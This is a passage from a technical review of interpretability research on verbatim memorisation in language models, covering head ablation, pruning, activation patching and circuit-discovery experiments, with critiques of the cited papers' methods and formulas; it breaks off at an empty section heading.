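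It also doesn't test rarity directly, because the keywords were characters, places and other topical terms, not words selected by corpus frequency. In *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, "Alice" identifies the book but occurs in too many passages to identify any one of them. Of the three keyword lists that Dinh and colleagues compared, the one that reduced recall most came from a general method for explaining model outputs. For *Alice*, that list included "be", "an", "had" and "in". Disrupting such frequent words changes many positions at once, and this list also made the output much more repetitive. Still, the result shows that common words can matter to recall.

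### Removing single heads

Chen and colleagues tested individual heads in six model families by replacing one head's output with the average output of the other heads in its layer. They then regenerated each memorised sequence and compared it with the original. (The printed formula gives a higher importance score when more tokens still match, which is the reverse of what the text describes. The rankings presumably use the intended direction.)

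For each sequence, the researchers selected the most important 20% of heads. They measured the overlap between two sets as the number of heads in both divided by the number in at least one. Within one type of text, such as code from a single source, the average overlap was 58 to 97%, depending on the model. Between different types it was 14 to 52%, compared with 11% for random sets.

A general rare-word lookup should use many of the same heads for every type of text. Some models had a few such heads, such as OLMo 3 32B, where 1.4% of heads were in the top fifth for every type. In Pythia 12B, no head was in the top fifth for every type, and only 0.14% were for more than 90% of types. Most heads that matter for recall therefore seem to matter only for some types of text.

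The distribution of the shared heads over layers was also more similar within a model family than between families. In Pythia 12B and OLMo 2 13B, they were most common in the early-middle layers, but OLMo 2 also had more of them in later layers. GPT-Neo was not tested, and the results give no reason to expect other models to have a counterpart to its head 2 in the same place. Eichin and colleagues, for example, found that removing a different head, head 0 in layer 0, nearly stopped recall in Pythia 1B.

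Chen and colleagues suggest that the widely shared heads may be specific to memorisation, but they ablated the heads only on memorised sequences, so the model could equally need them for any text. Separating the two explanations would require ablating the same heads while the model continues text it hasn't memorised.

### Pruning many heads

The pruning experiment in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* compared recall with ordinary performance. It gave each head an on-off gate and trained the gates to switch off as many heads as possible without making the model worse at predicting Wikipedia text. The training did not use memorised sequences. The table shows how many sequences each model could still reproduce from 32 tokens after this pruning, and after the same number of heads were removed at random.

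| Model | Heads removed | Perplexity: original / selected removed / random removed | Sequences reproduced: original / selected removed / random removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 729 of 1,200 | 10.08 / 9.16 / 146.82 | 5,540 / 473 / 330 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 396 of 1,024 | 7.56 / 7.32 / 18.30 | 20,000 / 2,875 / 4,326 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 374 of 1,024 | 6.90 / 6.73 / 17.20 | 20,000 / 3,500 / 4,751 |

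Removing the selected heads stopped most recall and slightly improved the models' predictions of ordinary text. Removing heads at random also stopped most recall, but it badly damaged the models. These results are strong evidence that memorised text depends on attention that the models don't need for at least some other text. The improvement may not extend to other tasks, because the gates were trained for this benchmark.

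When the researchers chose heads using LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, they got a different set. Removing that set also greatly reduced recall, though it had fewer heads. This counts against the idea that one small group of heads controls recall in these models. It doesn't rule out such a role for head 2 in GPT-Neo, a much smaller model that the experiment did not include.

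Before pruning, memorised text produced more concentrated attention than other text. Heads gave over 95% of their attention to a single position 1.76 times as often in GPT-2 XL and 1.40 times as often in Pythia 2.8B. Pruning reduced these differences. In Pythia, it also cut the average lead of the top predicted token over the second from 8.79 to 3.60 on memorised text, but only from 2.01 to 1.86 on other text.

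One would expect concentrated attention if a few tokens identify a passage, but the experiment didn't measure whether those tokens were rare. The researchers describe this part of their evidence as correlational. Memorised text is more predictable than the comparison text, which may explain some of the difference in attention.

### Bypassing whole layers

Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025), in *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, disabled attention one layer at a time by replacing the attention weights of every head in the layer with an identity matrix. Each position then received only its own value vector, so the layer could still transform information but not move it between tokens. They tested GPT-Neo models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters and Pythia models with 1.4 to 12 billion.

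Bypassing a layer in the last quarter of GPT-Neo 1.3B greatly reduced recall and barely changed its scores on other tasks. Bypassing an early layer eliminated nearly all recall but also reduced benchmark accuracy to chance. Bypassing later layers had a similar effect in Pythia, although larger models lost less of their recall. Menta and colleagues conclude that memorisation depends mainly on attention in the later layers.

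This seems to contradict the importance of layer 1 in GPT-Neo 125M, but the early-layer result can't settle the question. A model that can no longer write coherent text will fail to reproduce memorised passages wherever it stores them. Menta and colleagues offer a mathematical reason for the collapse. If bypassing a layer changes its output by $D$, their upper bound on the change after the next layer is roughly

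$$(1 + \lVert W \rVert)(1 + \alpha)\,\lVert D \rVert$$

where $\lVert W \rVert$ measures how much the next layer's MLP can stretch a vector and $\alpha$ is the attention that the last token gives to itself. Both factors are at least 1, so an early change may grow as it passes through the network. An upper bound doesn't show that it will, but the experiments suggest that it does.

The result for later layers may also reflect the strictness of the exact-match test, since a small loss of accuracy per token can prevent a long exact match. The same disturbance might barely change the score on a multiple-choice benchmark. Menta and colleagues found that the share of matching tokens also fell, but one early mistake in a generated continuation can cause many later mismatches. The later layers may therefore help to keep the output exact even if the model identifies the passage elsewhere.

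### Stopping recall without changing attention

Changing a model's MLPs can also stop its recall without changing its attention weights. In *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026) looked for MLP neurons that promote the next memorised token at chosen positions in the continuation. They then edited those neurons' output vectors, changing what the neurons add to the residual stream, to make that token less likely.

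The test covered 634 passages that OLMo 7B could reproduce closely, with at most five vector updates per passage. The model then generated 21 outputs from each original prefix, using greedy decoding, beam search and sampling. For 24% of the passages, at least one output still came close to the memorised continuation. For the rest, a few changes to MLP neurons prevented recall in all 21 attempts.

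These edits target the production of particular tokens, so an attention head could still have identified the passage earlier. Recall needs both the information that attention brings from the prefix and the MLP outputs that turn it into the next token, so interrupting either can be enough to prevent recall.

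## Swapping activations where recall starts or stops

Switching off a head can show that the model depends on it, but not that the head does anything specific to the passage under study. Activation patching between an intact prefix and an edited one is more selective because it changes only what differs between them.

### Two-way patching at the edited token

In the earlier example, replacing token 30 first changes the output at position 58. The model wrote the same seven tokens after both prefixes, so up to position 57 the two texts differ only in token 30. Any difference in its prediction for position 58 must therefore come from that token.

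Stoehr and colleagues used this contrast on 50 memorised passages, each with the edit that changed its continuation most. They copied activations at the edited token's position from the intact run into the edited run, and vice versa. They then measured how much each swap changed the NLL at the first changed token in the continuation.

Patching in the two directions can give different results, which Heimersheim and Nanda explain with logic gates. Suppose two heads carry information about "email" and recall needs both. Copying either head's value from the edited run into the intact one stops recall, but copying either head's intact value into the edited run doesn't restore it. If either head is enough, copying one edited value into the intact run has no effect, but copying one intact value into the edited run restores recall. Real models also have backup components, which in one earlier study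 made up for about 70% of what a disrupted component had contributed. A patch meant to stop recall may therefore understate how much a component matters.

Patching at a single position also can't show which later positions combine information from the edited token with the rest of the prefix, though it can show at which layers that information leaves the token. Swapping the whole vector at position 30 before the first layer undoes the edit. By the higher layers, later positions have already taken in information about token 30, and a swap at position 30 can't change what they took in. After the last layer, a swap there can't affect any other position.

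Stoehr and colleagues present the results as a heat map and barely discuss them. They write in one place that patching identified different components than the gradients did, and in another that their various methods identified similar ones. Some disagreement wouldn't be surprising, because the gradient scores that singled out head 2 in layer 1 describe small changes to weights and cover 50 output tokens, whereas patching swaps whole activations at one position and covers one token. Either way, the patching experiment gives no clear independent support for head 2.

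### Two sets of paired contexts

Lasy and colleagues looked for circuits in the same model, GPT-Neo 125M. They treated the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs. The graph has about 32,500 edges, each carrying the output of one node to a later node. Patching an edge changes what one node receives from another, while the other nodes still receive the original value.

Lasy and colleagues built their pairs of prompts from the divergence points they had found by shortening prefixes. The memorisation decision dataset is meant to capture the moment when the model enters a memorised text. One prompt in each pair stops just before the divergence point. In the biography of the South Korean fencer, for example, it stops before the full stop, where the model predicts "who" instead. The other prompt comes from a passage the model hasn't memorised, where it predicts the token that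 comes next in the first passage. For the fencer, this prompt is "Seong Nak-gun (born) is a South Korean sprinter", after which the model predicts a full stop. To keep the pairs similar in meaning, they chose the closest match according to the model's own embeddings.

The branch comparison dataset concerns whether the model stays in the memorised text. The two prompts in each pair share an opening, then one continues with the next token of the training text and the other with the token the model would have chosen. In the Fazalur Rehman pair, one prompt ends in "field" and leads to "hockey", while the other ends in "politician" and leads to "who".

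Lasy and colleagues call the first prompt of each pair clean and the second corrupted. Copying activations from the corrupted run into the clean run (noising) shows what breaks the clean behaviour, and the reverse (denoising) shows what restores it. The labels are easy to misread in the decision dataset, where the clean prompt is the one on which the model fails to follow the training text. Breaking the clean behaviour there means making the memorised token appear, whereas in the branch dataset it means stopping recall.

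### How the edges are scored

Testing every edge separately would take tens of thousands of runs for each pair. Lasy and colleagues instead used edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), a method that Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, introduced to estimate the effects from gradients. The score of the edge from node $u$ to node $v$ is

$$s(u,v) = (z'_u - z_u) \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial L\left(e' + \frac{k}{m}(e - e')\right)}{\partial r_v}$$

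Here $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the clean and corrupted prompts, $r_v$ is the input to $v$, and $e$ and $e'$ are the token embeddings of the two prompts. $L$ is the quantity of interest, such as the logit of the memorised token. The method averages the gradient over $m = 5$ blends of the two prompts.

Averaging the gradients helps with saturation. In an invented one-dimensional example, the output of $u$ differs by 2 between the prompts, and the gradients at the five blends are 0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0. The average gradient is 0.2, so the edge scores 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. Plain edge attribution patching uses only the gradient at the last blend, which is the clean prompt, so it would give this edge a score of 0.

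The plain method can be quite inaccurate. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared the method's scores with the effects of real patches and found an $R^2$ of only 0.27. In tests on GPT-2 small, circuits from EAP-IG reproduced the model's behaviour at least as well as those from the plain method, though circuits based on real patches sometimes did better than both.

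After scoring the edges, Lasy and colleagues searched for the smallest set with a faithfulness of at least 85%. Hanna and colleagues define this score as

$$F = \frac{p - b'}{b - b'}$$

where $b$ is the whole model's performance on the clean prompts, $b'$ its performance on the corrupted prompts, and $p$ its performance with the patch. A patch that restores the clean behaviour completely scores 1. For patches that break it, the scores in Lasy and colleagues run the other way, so that 1 means the patch had the same effect as corrupting every edge.

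### Circuits of 141 and 14 edges

The search found a circuit of 141 edges for the decision task and one of 14 edges for the branch task. Their sizes depended heavily on the measure of success used. For each measure, the table gives the smallest circuit that reached 85%.

| Task and direction | Measure | Edges | Share of all edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision: make the memorised token appear | Its lead over the rival token | 141 | 0.43% |
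| Decision: make the memorised token appear | Its logit | 1,923 | 5.92% |
| Decision: restore the rival token | The rival's logit | 1,923 | 5.92% |
| Branch: stop recall | Share of prompts where the memorised token ranks first | 14 | 0.04% |
| Branch: stop recall | The memorised token's logit | 78 | 0.24% |
| Branch: bring recall back | Share of prompts where the rival token ranks first | 14 | 0.04% |
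| Branch: bring recall back | The memorised token's logit | 141 | 0.43% |

A compact decision circuit exists for only one direction and one measure. Raising the memorised token's lead is easier than raising its logit, because a patch can also increase the lead by lowering the rival token's logit. Lasy and colleagues considered circuits with 5% of edges or more too noisy to test further, so they did not verify a circuit for restoring the rival token in the decision task.

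They were also sceptical of the 14-edge circuit because it was so small. It may be small because the prompts in a branch pair differ only in their last token. The patched edges have to carry that difference, while the rest of the network can still use the name, nationality and biography layout that both prompts share. Fourteen edges might be enough for this, but they wouldn't be enough to recall a passage by themselves.

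### Applying each circuit to the other task

On the branch task, patching the decision circuit's 141 edges lowered the share of prompts where the memorised token ranked first from 97.4% to 12.9% (the paper's text gives 12%). Corrupting every edge in the model lowered it to 13.3%, so the circuit had a faithfulness of 1.00. When Lasy and colleagues patched the same 141 edges in the opposite direction, the memorised token returned to first place in 68.9% of prompts. A larger decision circuit with 332 edges raised this to 88.0%.

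The figure of 13% is the lowest one would expect from a model that switched cleanly to the other branch, because in about one pair in eight the two branches lead to the same next token and a prediction can be right for both. The patched model didn't always switch cleanly, ranking the rival token first in only 61.4% of prompts, compared with 94.5% when every edge carried corrupted values. It must have predicted a third token in at least a quarter of cases. Part of the apparent success in blocking recall therefore came from disrupting the prediction rather than moving it to the other branch.

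Transfer in the reverse direction was poor. In the decision task, the memorised token starts 1.36 logits behind its rival, and corrupting every edge puts it 4.32 ahead. The branch circuits achieved this much of the change:

| Branch circuit | Memorised token's lead after patching | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 14 edges | 0.98 | 0.41 |
| 78 edges | 2.02 | 0.59 |
| 141 edges | 2.77 | 0.73 |

With 14 edges, the memorised token overtook its rival on average only because the rival lost more. The memorised token's own logit fell from 11.66 to 8.68, when it should have risen to 13.74. Restoring the rival worked no better. Its logit should have risen from 9.40 to 13.02, but the largest branch circuit raised it only to 11.35, and the 14-edge circuit lowered it to 8.06. (The paper gives the 14-edge circuit a faithfulness of 0.38 here, but the formula gives about −0.37, so a minus sign seems to be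 missing.)

Lasy and colleagues conclude that circuits that can start recall can also maintain it, but some circuits can only maintain it. They suggest that a small trigger circuit controls when the model uses memorised text, and that the text is stored more widely in the model.

The comparison isn't quite fair, however, because the decision circuit has ten times as many edges as the smallest branch circuit. When both circuits have 141 edges, their faithfulness scores for breaking the clean behaviour are 1.00 and 0.73, a much smaller difference. The two tests also use different measures. On the branch task, a circuit gets full credit for a prompt as soon as the memorised token loses first place. The decision task measures the size of the lead, so a patch that puts the memorised token just ahead gets only partial credit. Even the 14-edge circuit might look fairly successful if the measure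 counted only which of the two tokens was ahead. The results do show some asymmetry, but probably less than the headline scores suggest.

### Applying the circuits to other kinds of text

Lasy and colleagues found both circuits using Wikipedia biographies, then tested them on three other parts of the Pile: code from GitHub, emails from the company Enron, and web pages from Common Crawl. They ran only the branch task. The table shows the percentage of prompts where the memorised token ranked first.

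| Text | Unpatched: memorised branch / other branch | After blocking: decision / branch circuit | After inducing: decision / branch circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 77.6 / 9.9 | 9.3 / 10.2 | 50.0 / 31.5 |
| Enron emails | 86.4 / 19.6 | 3.3 / 20.5 | 51.5 / 22.8 |
| Common Crawl | 90.5 / 5.2 | 5.2 / 4.5 | 47.4 / 23.8 |

Both circuits blocked recall about as well as corrupting the whole network did. They were much less successful at inducing recall, especially the branch circuit, which raised the memorised token's share on the emails only from 19.6% to 22.8%. Lasy and colleagues infer that the mechanisms that prevent recall work across kinds of text, while those that induce it depend more on context.

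The results give only limited support for a difference between kinds of text. The decision circuit recovered about 66% of the gap between the two branches on Wikipedia, where it was found, and 48 to 59% elsewhere. This drop is modest, and inducing recall was already difficult on Wikipedia.

Blocking may have worked everywhere because it is an easier test. A patch only has to push one token out of first place, and almost any serious disturbance will do that. On Common Crawl, after patching the 14-edge circuit, the memorised token ranked first in 4.5% of prompts and its rival in 18.0%, so the model predicted neither token in more than three quarters of cases. Corrupting every edge put the rival first in 82.3%. As with the random removal of heads in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, a fall in recall is hard to interpret unless the model still predicts sensibly.

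Lasy and colleagues propose that blocking might work simply by promoting alternative tokens. That fits the results, but it would mean the circuit isn't specific to memorised text. They found that random sets of edges had faithfulness close to 0, which shows that the selected edges matter, but they might matter just as much for text the model hasn't memorised.

### What else differs within the pairs

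A patch traces every difference between two prompts, so a pair can isolate memorisation only if little else changes. The decision pairs don't meet this condition. When the model predicts a full stop after "South Korean sprinter", it isn't recalling the fencer's biography, and by construction the sprinter's passage isn't memorised. Patching from that prompt shows which edges can make the model predict a full stop in this kind of sentence. The memorised text may follow the full stop, but the edges that produced the full stop may have nothing to do with recall.

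Another decision pair, from the József Farkas biography, shows the problem more clearly. The memorised token after "He competed" is "at". The partner prompt is about a football referee and ends "He officiated", and the model again predicts "at". The verb alone could explain this prediction, since people normally officiate at an event. A circuit found from such pairs may therefore be partly a circuit for choosing prepositions.

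The branch pairs at least contain the memorised text, but their last tokens differ in meaning. "Hockey" is likely after "Pakistani field" and unlikely after "Pakistani politician", whether or not the model has memorised the passage. The random replacements in Stoehr and colleagues' edited prefixes can also change the meaning of a sentence, but the edited token is often far from the output, and the edited and unedited texts are otherwise identical up to the first changed output token. Pairs like these, with several replacements per passage, would have been a useful check on the circuits.

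These problems weaken the evidence for separate mechanisms but don't show that the idea is wrong, and it has some support in a simpler setting. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) studied transformers on a toy problem in which a symbolic label indicates which time series from earlier in the prompt to resume. The circuits for predicting the first and second tokens after the label were completely distinct, and models learned to continue a series before they learned to start one correctly. However, the models in that task recall material from the prompt, whereas verbatim memorisation depends on text stored in the weights.

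### Failure under zero and mean ablation

As a further check, Lasy and colleagues replaced activations with zeros or with averages over the clean or corrupted prompts, rather than with activations from the matching prompt. A circuit that captures a general mechanism should still have some recognisable effect with these replacements. The table shows the results for breaking the clean behaviour.

| Circuit and measure | Matching prompt | Zeros | Clean average | Corrupted average |
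|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision: memorised token's lead, in logits | 4.1 | 1.04 | 2.36 | 2.22 |
| Branch: memorised token ranks first | 11.25% | 0.00% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The decision circuit lost much of its effect. From a starting lead of −1.36, the averages still produced about 65% of the full change, and zeros produced about 42%. The results for restoring the rival token are hard to interpret because this circuit didn't work in that direction even with activations from the matching prompt.

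The branch circuit failed more completely, with the model evidently following neither branch. Some pairs have the same next token on both branches, so a model that had switched to the other branch would still score about 13% in the blocking tests. A share of 0% is therefore not a sign of perfect blocking. In the tests meant to restore recall, the rival token ranked first in 0.10 to 0.15% of prompts, when it should also have ranked first in about 13%.

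The paper doesn't state whether these ablations replaced the circuit's own edges or all the others. If they replaced only the 14 edges, the model needs those edges to make any sensible prediction, which counts against the edges having a special role in recall. If they replaced the other 99.96%, a collapse is unsurprising and gives little evidence about the circuit.

Lasy and colleagues reply that such failures are expected, because these ablations often push activations too far outside their normal range for the model to process them. This defence is reasonable when the ablation replaces activations with zeros. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) note in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that zero is an arbitrary value and can take a model well outside its usual range. They also found that small changes in the method can greatly alter a circuit's score, so the score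 always depends on both the circuit and the test.

The defence is weaker for averages. Miller and colleagues regard them as closer to normal activations than zeros are, and Hanna and colleagues expected them to give results similar to patching. But replacing an activation with an average also removes whatever varies between prompts, including names and final words, and the model needs this information to continue any text. That could explain the failure even if the averages were within the normal range.

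Swapping activations between natural prompts doesn't guarantee normal values either. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. Suppose a model's normal activations fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), both normal activations, gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the origin and so outside the circle. Patching a few edges similarly gives a component inputs from two different prompts. The mixture may be harmless, but it can also activate pathways the model doesn't normally use, and even produce the result the experimenter hoped for.

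Lasy and colleagues' objection to the ablations therefore applies to some extent to their own patches. The objection may explain why the circuits failed, but the positive evidence for the circuits still depends on the particular pairs the authors constructed.

### Whether another search would find the same circuits

Even with better pairs, finding different circuits wouldn't necessarily mean that the mechanisms differ. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for the simple task of copying a token from earlier in the prompt. They varied only how common the tokens were. The circuits for rare and common tokens had different edges, but worked about equally well on each other's prompts. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. Repeated searches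 on tokens of similar frequency also found different edges that served the same function.

This makes transfer between tasks a better test than comparing lists of edges, and Lasy and colleagues were right to run it. But they don't report repeating any of their searches on a fresh sample of pairs. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated circuit searches on 100 resampled versions of each dataset, using GPT-2 small and two versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The circuits changed substantially with the sample and the method's settings. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) proposes an alternative to EAP-IG whose circuits overlap as much as EAP-IG's or more when the data is resampled, and often more. Without repeated searches, it isn't clear whether another sample of biographies would yield the same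 14 edges, or how much the transfer scores would vary.

The results also depend on the search method. In the copying task, small circuits from EAP-IG recovered 2 to 15% of the model's accuracy in Pythia models with more than 160 million parameters. A slower method that tests edges with real patches recovered 79 to 99% with circuits of the same size. EAP-IG may have worked better in GPT-Neo 125M, which is smaller than those models and was tested on a different task, but Lasy and colleagues recommend checking their circuits with direct patching.

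They also acknowledge that a single model of this size may not be representative. Larger models could spread recall over more components, which would fit with Eichin and colleagues finding no single decisive head in the larger Pythia models. The proposed division between starting and continuing recall is therefore a plausible hypothesis about one small model. A stronger test would give the same prompt to a model that has memorised the passage and one that hasn't, so that differences in wording couldn't affect the comparison.

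## Recall that depends on many prefix tokens

Huang, Yang and Potts made such a pair of models for *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, the source of the Harry Potter prompts and the shuffled sequences. Their results are the strongest evidence against the idea that a single prefix token triggers recall of a whole passage.

### Two models from one checkpoint

The treatment model is a Pythia checkpoint that continued training with the inserted texts. The control model continued from the same checkpoint on the same data, in the same order, but without those texts. In the main runs, the inserted texts made up less than 0.04% of the training data, so the two models stay nearly identical except for what the treatment model learns from those texts. The researchers can therefore copy activations between the models, as well as between two prompts in the same model.

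### Swapping in random text

Huang and colleagues tested which parts of the prefix a recalled token depends on. They gave the treatment model the prefix and the memorised text up to that token, then replaced the residual stream at one prefix position in one layer with the vector the model computes there for a random text from the Pile. They checked whether the model still predicted the memorised token, and repeated the test with different random texts for every prefix position and layer.

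In higher layers, a swap removes not only the token but also whatever its position has taken in from earlier tokens.

Write $p_l$ for the share of swaps at location $l$ (one position in one layer) that the memorised token survives. The paper defines the dependency score of the token at step $t$ as

$$d_t = 1 - \max_{l}\, p_l$$

A score of 1 should mean strong dependence on the prefix, and 0 none. Suppose four locations have survival rates of 0.98, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.30. The highest rate is 0.98, so the score is 1 − 0.98 = 0.02, even though swaps at the fourth location remove the token 70% of the time. By this formula, a token depends on the prefix only if swaps at each location, taken separately, would usually remove it.

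The formula presumably contains a mistake. Huang and colleagues probably meant the score to use the lowest survival rate instead of the highest, which would give $1 - 0.30 = 0.70$ in the example. They write that the first generated token always scores 1, because the model predicts it directly from the last layer's vector at the end of the prefix, and swapping that vector removes the token. This is true only if the score uses the lowest rate, and the published results also make sense only in that case.

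Huang and colleagues applied the test to 50 inserted sequences, some of them shuffled, in a 160-million-parameter model. Many recalled tokens did not depend on the prefix, and the share of tokens that depended on it fell as the continuation went on. Tokens that didn't depend on the prefix often followed from nearby text, as a closing bracket follows from an opening one. Recall of unstructured text relied more on several rare prefix tokens. The researchers saw similar patterns in a 6.9-billion-parameter model, using 50 sequences it had memorised from the Pile.

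The swaps also affected recall at surprisingly high layers. At layer 4 of 12 in the smaller model, each token that depended on the prefix still relied on about one prefix position on average. If the model needed only the identity of a word, later positions could have copied it by then. Huang and colleagues conclude that recall depends on more abstract features, which the model has built from the words by the middle layers. One position may therefore hold information from several prefix tokens, and different recalled tokens may rely on different positions.

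The test changes only one location at a time, so, like single-token edits, it can miss dependence when either of two prefix tokens is enough for recall. There is stronger evidence that no single location holds the whole passage, because swaps at such a location should have removed nearly every recalled token.

Attention weights also suggest that recall depends on nearby text. In *Guess or Recall?*, Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025) trained small classifiers to sort passages by the attention weights that Pythia models (2.8 to 12 billion parameters) produced for them. The classifiers worked best with three groups: passages the model hadn't memorised, memorised passages it could largely guess from the prefix, and the remaining memorised passages, which the paper calls recalled. Recalled passages differed mainly in the upper layers, in the attention from each token to the few before it. Guessed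 passages stood out in the lower layers, often because the prefix contained repeated text.

Dentan and colleagues also found that 54% of the samples in Stoehr and colleagues' dataset were code. They suggest that the lower-layer head in GPT-Neo mostly reflects the regular syntax of code, and that the finding is unlikely to apply to all memorised text. But their own evidence is indirect, because a pattern can identify a type of passage without causing the model to reproduce it.

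### Tokens that need no memory of the passage

The control model could predict about a quarter of roughly 2,000 tokens from 120 memorised sequences. Some of those sequences were shuffled and therefore hard to predict, so the share for ordinary text is probably higher.

Predicting a quarter of the tokens correctly is very different from reproducing a quarter of the passages. If the control had an independent 25% chance at each token, it would get four in a row right about 0.4% of the time. Real tokens aren't independent, but a model can predict many individual words of a passage through ordinary language modelling without being able to reproduce the passage.

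The exceptions are passages that follow a simple pattern, which a model can complete by continuing the pattern. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) calls this reconstruction. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) measured how often a model can complete a passage that has been removed from the training data. They trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, collected 50-token sequences that each model completed from the first 25 tokens, deleted those sequences from the data and trained new models from scratch.

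When the researchers deleted only exact copies of the 50 tokens, the new models still completed up to 40% of the sequences. General knowledge of language doesn't explain most of these completions, because the researchers found near-copies in the data for every such sequence they checked. When they deleted any stretch of text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a sequence, the models completed only about 1%, and a larger share of those were simple patterns such as counting in Roman numerals.

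In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models on versions of a new text, each with about half its tokens replaced at random. Even a model with 0.5 billion parameters learned to produce the original word for word. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports a related result for a model in the OLMo 2 family, which completed 74.4% of test sequences verbatim without having seen them verbatim in training. A model can therefore assemble a passage from overlapping pieces without having learned it as one unbroken sequence.

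Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, looked for the tokens in a passage that do require memory. They compared a model with a reference model that had seen less of the text, using the score

$$\omega_t = \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \log p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

If both models give "is" a high probability after "Alice's phone number", the score for "is" is close to 0. The digits that follow score highly if only the first model has learned them. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, the highest-scoring 10% of positions accounted for 30 to 89% of the total positive score.

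The division isn't clean, since 47 to 94% of positions scored above 0, most of them only slightly. Zhang, Shang and Li also warn that a high score doesn't prove the model has memorised the token at that position, because the model may have learned more about the subject than the reference model has. Still, the uneven scores fit the view that a model memorises some tokens of a passage and fills in many of the others.

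### Swaps between the two models

Huang and colleagues tested whether activations from the treatment model would help the control predict tokens it couldn't predict on its own. They ran both 160-million-parameter models on the same prefix and copied activations from the treatment model into the control. Swapping the residual stream after the last layer made the control produce the next memorised token in 85% of cases. Some swaps produced two memorised tokens, but almost none produced four.

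Huang and colleagues see this as further evidence that no single part of the model's state contains the passage. But for the last layer, the experiment's design largely explains the failure. A vector there determines only the next token, and later positions can't use it. If the control then had a 25% chance of predicting each further token, it would produce two memorised tokens in $0.85 \times 0.25$, or 21%, of cases and four in about 1%. Swaps in lower layers are more informative, because later positions can use the copied information. Their failure suggests that the model can't recall everything from one state at the end of the prefix, and that later steps also need the weights it learned from the passage.

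The same experiment measured how much of the work the control's own weights could do. For the MLP in a given layer, the researchers compared three swaps:

- $p_{\mathrm{none}}$ is the success rate when they copy the other activations at that layer but leave the control's MLP with its own input and output.
- $p_{\mathrm{in}}$ is the rate when they also give the control's MLP the treatment model's input.
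- $p_{\mathrm{out}}$ is the rate when they copy the output of the treatment model's MLP as well.

The share of the MLP's effect that the control can reproduce is then

$$R = \frac{p_{\mathrm{in}} - p_{\mathrm{none}}}{p_{\mathrm{out}} - p_{\mathrm{none}}}$$

If the rates were 20%, 50% and 70%, $R$ would be 30/50, or 0.6. The control's MLP, which never trained on the passage, would provide 60% of the benefit of the MLP that did.

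In most layers, $R$ was above 0.5 for both MLPs and attention. It was lowest, at around 0.3, for the MLPs in layers 1 and 3 and the attention in layers 1 and 4, so these are the most likely places for memorised information. Even in these components, the control's weights accounted for nearly a third of the effect. The result gives some support to Stoehr and colleagues' emphasis on lower layers, although the models are different.

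Training with some weights frozen gave a similar result. When only the MLPs were trained and each text appeared once every 10,000 examples, the model memorised about 40 tokens on average, roughly 80% as many as a model with no frozen weights. When each text appeared only once every 50,000 examples, the model with frozen weights failed to memorise the texts. If a text is frequent enough, a model can recall much of it using attention patterns learned from other texts.

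### How one changed token spreads

Replacing "email" removed 45 tokens of a memorised continuation, which can happen even if many recalled tokens don't depend on the prefix. Under greedy decoding, every output token becomes part of the context for the next, so an edit that directly changes only one output token can indirectly change the rest.

Suppose a model has memorised the sentence "The Tuesday ferry sails from Oban, gateway to the isles", and the prefix ends at "from". The experimenter replaces "Tuesday" with "Friday". In this example, the port depends on the day, and the description depends on the port.

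| True continuation | Depends on | Model's own output after the edit | Prediction after the edit, given the true text so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oban | "Tuesday" | Mallaig | Mallaig |
| , | the place name before it | , | , |
| gateway | "Oban" | a | gateway |
| to | "gateway" | busy | to |
| the | "gateway to" | fishing | the |
| isles | "Oban" and "gateway" | port | isles |

The edit to "Tuesday" directly affects only the prediction of "Oban", but it lowers EM from 6 to 0 because the later tokens depend on "Oban". When the model receives the true text at each step, it still gets five of the six tokens right.

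The random-text swaps correspond to the last column because Huang and colleagues supplied the memorised text up to the token they were testing. EM corresponds to the column before it. A token can therefore have a dependency score near 0 and still disappear when an edit changes an earlier output token. In the newsletter form, the first changed token was at position 56. "Email" may have directly affected only that prediction, and the changed token may then have caused the loss of the other 44.

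Lasy and colleagues give an example from a biography of a Polish weightlifter. In the training text, a full stop follows the word "weightlifter", and GPT-Neo then predicts "He". If "who" replaces the full stop, the model predicts "competed", even though the earlier text is unchanged.

One early token can also correct an answer. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) gave models the beginning of the correct answer to factual questions they had answered wrongly. For Llama 3.1 8B, the first token alone corrected more errors than all longer openings combined. Part of the effect may come from the hint, since knowing that an Olympic city starts with "P" makes "Paris" easy to guess. These were short answers rather than memorised passages, but the results show how strongly the first output token can affect what follows.

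Experimenters can check for this kind of spread by restoring the true token at the first changed position and letting the model continue. If the model returns to the passage, the rest of the continuation didn't need the edited token. The individual NLL terms give similar information, because each is computed from the true text. In the ferry example, only the term for "Oban" would rise much. If many terms rise, the edited token probably affects much of the continuation directly.

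### Different prefixes, same recall

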